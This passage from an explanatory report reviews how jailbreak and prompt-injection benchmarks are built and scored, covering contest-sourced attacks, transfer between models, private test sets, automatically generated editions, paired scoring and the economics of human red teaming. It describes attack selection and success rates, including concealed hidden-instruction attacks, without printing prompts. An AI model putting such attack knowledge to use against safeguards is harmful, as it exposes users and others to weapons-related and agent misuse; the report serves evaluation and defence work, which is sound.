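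Some developers might instead keep only attacks that transfer, meaning they work on several models. Neither contest did this, but Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 attacks on every model, so their results suggest how such a rule would work. Of the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

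Selecting attacks that transfer between models would therefore keep many of the strongest ones, including some that only one person had found, but it would remove attacks that exploit a weakness peculiar to one model. Such weaknesses seem to exist, since the most successful tactics differed between model families and between coding, web browsing and other kinds of work. A company that uses only one model has good reason to care about attacks that work only on that model.

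Averaging can hide strong attacks even when they stay in the benchmark. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 make up only 1.6% of the 2,679. A new model that fell to all 44 but resisted the rest would have an attack success rate of 1.6%, better than Opus 4.5's 2.5% on the same set. Reporting results separately for attacks that had beaten strong models would reveal this weakness.

Luck also affects which attacks are selected. Suppose contestants send 100 different attacks that each work 10% of the time. About ten will succeed and become candidates for the benchmark, but only about one of those ten will work when rerun. In the concealment contest, many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. Reruns succeeded at least 50% of the time on the Claude and GPT models, so most of those models' weaknesses were not flukes. Dziemian and colleagues recommend running each attack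 several times, which they couldn't do at this scale.

### Private test items

A developer can train a model on any attack that is public, so contest organisers keep most of theirs private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the largest project of this kind covered here. The company's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the items private, and its public contests supply attacks. In early December 2026, the tracker listed 17 benchmarks, along with reports on 78 models. Gray Swan had held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

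The newest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The tracker's tests on chemical and biological weapons include both single-message and multi-message attacks, unlike the six benchmarks that relied on single messages. The score is the chance that one attempt works. On the chemical test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7%. Both models were released in November 2026. At a 1.4% success rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%).

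As with BELLS, outsiders have to trust the people who run the test, because they can't tell from these percentages whether the hidden attacks are varied and up to date, or whether the judge scored them correctly.

Dziemian and colleagues offer a partial solution. They published the testing software so anyone can try their own attacks in the same scenarios, and they will run the full benchmark on request. The UK and US government AI institutes received the complete data and could check it. The researchers publicly released 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Releasing these does little harm, but they are a poor guide to the benchmark's strongest attacks.

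The benchmark is also only partly private, because the AI companies that took part received all the attacks on their own models and on open ones. This helps them fix weaknesses, but a company could also train its next model on some of the test. If that model then did well on the same attacks, people outside the company would need new attacks to tell whether it had become harder to attack in general or had only learned to resist the old ones.

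### Generating a new edition automatically

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tried to make new editions of a benchmark easy to produce. Their program takes HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours and runs several existing attack methods, including TAP, against four small open models. From the large pool of attack prompts this produces, the program selects 500, mainly by how many of the four models each prompt broke. The researchers send the same 500 prompts to every model they test. To make a new edition, they run the program again and can add newer models and attack methods.

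The selection rule makes a large difference, as the results on ten other models show.

| Selection rule | Average attack success rate | Share of the 200 behaviours still in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 95% |
| Prompts that broke the most small models | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| The best prompts for each behaviour in turn | 73.3% | 100% |
| The best prompt for each behaviour, then the most successful of the rest | 80.3% | 100% |

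Choosing prompts purely by success left out 45 of the 200 behaviours. Choosing one prompt for each behaviour first prevented this and lowered the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues protect behaviours in this way but not tactics, so a prompt with an unusual tactic that breaks one of the four models still ranks below a prompt with a familiar tactic that breaks three. Reserving places for each tactic might fix this, though the program would need a way to recognise tactics that nobody had listed.

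New editions mostly agree on how models rank. When the researchers made a second edition with none of the prompts from the first, the two disagreed on the order of only 4 of the 45 possible pairs of models. Kendall's τ was therefore

1 − 2 × 4/45 ≈ 0.82

But both editions used the same attack methods, so they could agree and still miss the same tactics. One result suggests that they do miss something important. Llama 3 8B with the RR defence scored as the safest model, and 7.0% of the prompts succeeded against it. In the trial by Li and colleagues, people broke the same defence on 51.7% of HarmBench behaviours. The two tests had different rules, but a buyer who saw only the 7.0% would have been badly misled about how well the model resists human attackers.

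Zhang and colleagues also made an edition with multi-message conversations. Each conversation includes answers from one of the small models, and the model under test has to continue from there. The test includes the gradual build-up that people use, but the attacker's later messages respond to the small model's answers and can't change when the model under test behaves differently. Any benchmark that replays saved conversations has this problem. The researchers say their method should complement red teaming by people or programs, not replace it.

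Developers can also keep the task and change its surroundings. *OpenART* (2026) builds scenarios for AI agents from a harmless task, a working software environment and a hidden set of rules that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. It then changes the environment without changing what the task and rules mean. This could expose failures that new wording alone would not, and fixed rules make results easier to compare. But the designers still have to decide in advance what counts as unsafe.

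### Scores with and without attacks

The resilience gap is the drop in a model's share of safe answers under attack. It comes from a benchmark by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark's first version.

Using the same requests and the same judge with and without the attack helps separate the attack's effect from everything else. If the judge is too lenient by the same amount in both runs, the error cancels out. A HarmBench score for one attack method doesn't show how much that method added unless the result for plain requests is also reported.

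The gap between a model's scores with and without an attack can mislead on its own. Suppose model A answers safely 98% of the time without an attack and 88% with one, while model B answers safely 75% of the time without an attack and 73% with one. Model B has the smaller gap, 2 points against 10, but is much less safe in both conditions. MLCommons therefore also publishes grades for both runs.

Version 0.5 of the benchmark appeared as a draft in October 2025. It used jailbreaks that were already public, and its plain requests came from a practice set that developers can use while building their models. MLCommons tested 39 systems and withheld their names, so customers couldn't use the results to choose one. No system did better under attack than without it, and none scored above "Good", the third-highest grade, for resisting attacks.

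In the later version 1.0, by contrast, three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested did better under attack. These models may have recognised well-known jailbreaks, though the comparison is loose because the models, prompts and judges had changed between the versions. Paired scoring can't make up for a missing tactic, but developers could use it as easily with fresh attacks from a contest as with old ones.

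### Old attacks and comparison over time

Contest attacks stop working over time, but not all at once. The attacks from spring 2025 still worked on two models that had not been in the contest. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the saved attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the drop occurs because the set includes attacks chosen for having worked on the older model. In 2026, OpenAI replayed human-written attacks from a late-2025 contest on GPT-5.6, and none worked.

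The remedy is to replace the attacks, but that makes it harder to tell whether models are improving. The average success rate for hidden instructions was 27.1% in the spring 2025 contest, while rates in the later concealment contest ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. These figures can't show whether models improved over the year, because the later contest had different scenarios and participants, also required attackers to hide the attack, and calculated its rates differently.

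Testing some old models on the new attacks would help separate changes in the models from changes in the attacks. Suppose an old model fails on 30% of the attacks in one edition of a benchmark, and a new model fails on 30% in the next. If the old model fails on 60% of the new edition, the new attacks are harder to resist and the new model is much better, even though its score matches the old model's original score. This works only while the old models remain available, and companies often withdraw them.

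New attacks can also keep an existing test useful. Nasr and colleagues kept AgentDojo's tasks but replaced its fixed attack with a search for attacks, so the much higher success rate was clearly due to the attacks, not the scenarios.

Measuring security in money might make comparisons easier. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This figure can stay meaningful when attack methods change, because a new trick that makes attacks cheaper lowers it. The estimate still depends on the skill of the people making it, who can price only the attacks they know.

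### The people who write the attacks

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming should keep skilled people involved. They describe a workforce of employed experts, outsourced contractors, crowdworkers paid by the task and unpaid volunteers. They argue that companies treat these workers' time mainly as a cost to reduce, when automation could instead help the workers get better at red teaming.

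Their argument rests mostly on a comparison with content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform should remove. Platforms automated much of this work to save money. The people who remained had to work faster, often with low pay and little support, and many left. Automated systems also removed harmless posts about sensitive subjects and missed hate speech in places such as Myanmar, where moderators needed local knowledge. Red teaming could lose expertise in the same way if companies rely on attacks that work everywhere and stop paying people who understand a particular community or profession.

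The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't test whether people find attacks that machines miss. Moderators judge posts that other people wrote, while red teamers have to invent attacks, and the trials of people against machines gave mixed results. The concealment contest supports the argument better, because single contestants supplied most of the templates that worked widely. A company that cut its testing staff at random could easily lose someone like that.

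There is also a case for automation. Red teamers read disturbing material, which can cause lasting psychological harm, and writing similar prompts all day is exhausting. The researchers propose tools that reduce this exposure without taking decisions away from people, such as software that makes disturbing images look like drawings, and training that introduces harmful material gradually. They also suggest having people write the original attacks and a program produce the variations. WildTeaming similarly uses a program to build attacks from tactics found in users' chats.

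Contests put much of the financial risk on the contestants. In both contests described above, the prize money averaged about $86 per participant. Skilled people with many successes presumably earned far more, and most of the others little or nothing. In the November 2026 contest, about three-quarters of participants had no success. Putting the risk on contestants keeps the cost per attack low, but it could discourage them from spending a week on an original idea that may fail when a known template would probably earn something.

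Organisers can offer more money. In October 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the company and leading AI labs announced a contest with $300,000 in prizes, their largest pool so far. A university group would struggle to match that prize pool even once. Dziemian and colleagues hope to renew their benchmark every quarter, which is realistic mainly for a company with sponsors.

### What the sellers gain

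The companies that promote human red teaming also sell it. Oathout and colleagues describe methods that Scale AI uses for paying clients. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises testing and protective software that draw on the work of more than 23,000 contest participants. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, also from Gray Swan, offers AI companies findings they can cite in the documents that accompany a new model. Zou (2025), who works at Gray Swan, argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that static benchmarks give a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt to the target. This criticism also applies to Gray Swan's contest attacks when they are sent unchanged to every model.

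Gray Swan may also be testing its own product. In December 2026, its tracker added a prompt-injection result for a Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to be a version with the company's own protection. The company has published an independence policy, but readers who can't see the test items can't directly check that it treats this model like the others.

These interests give little reason to doubt the attacks themselves, since tens of thousands of successes were recorded and the paper by Dziemian and colleagues has co-authors from rival AI companies and two governments. The rankings deserve more caution. Anthropic proposed the concealment contest and commented on its design, and its Claude models ranked as the most resistant. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, which removes one source of bias. But the organisers chose the scenarios, switched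 off reasoning for most of the models and set the threshold for success, and any of these choices could favour one company's models.
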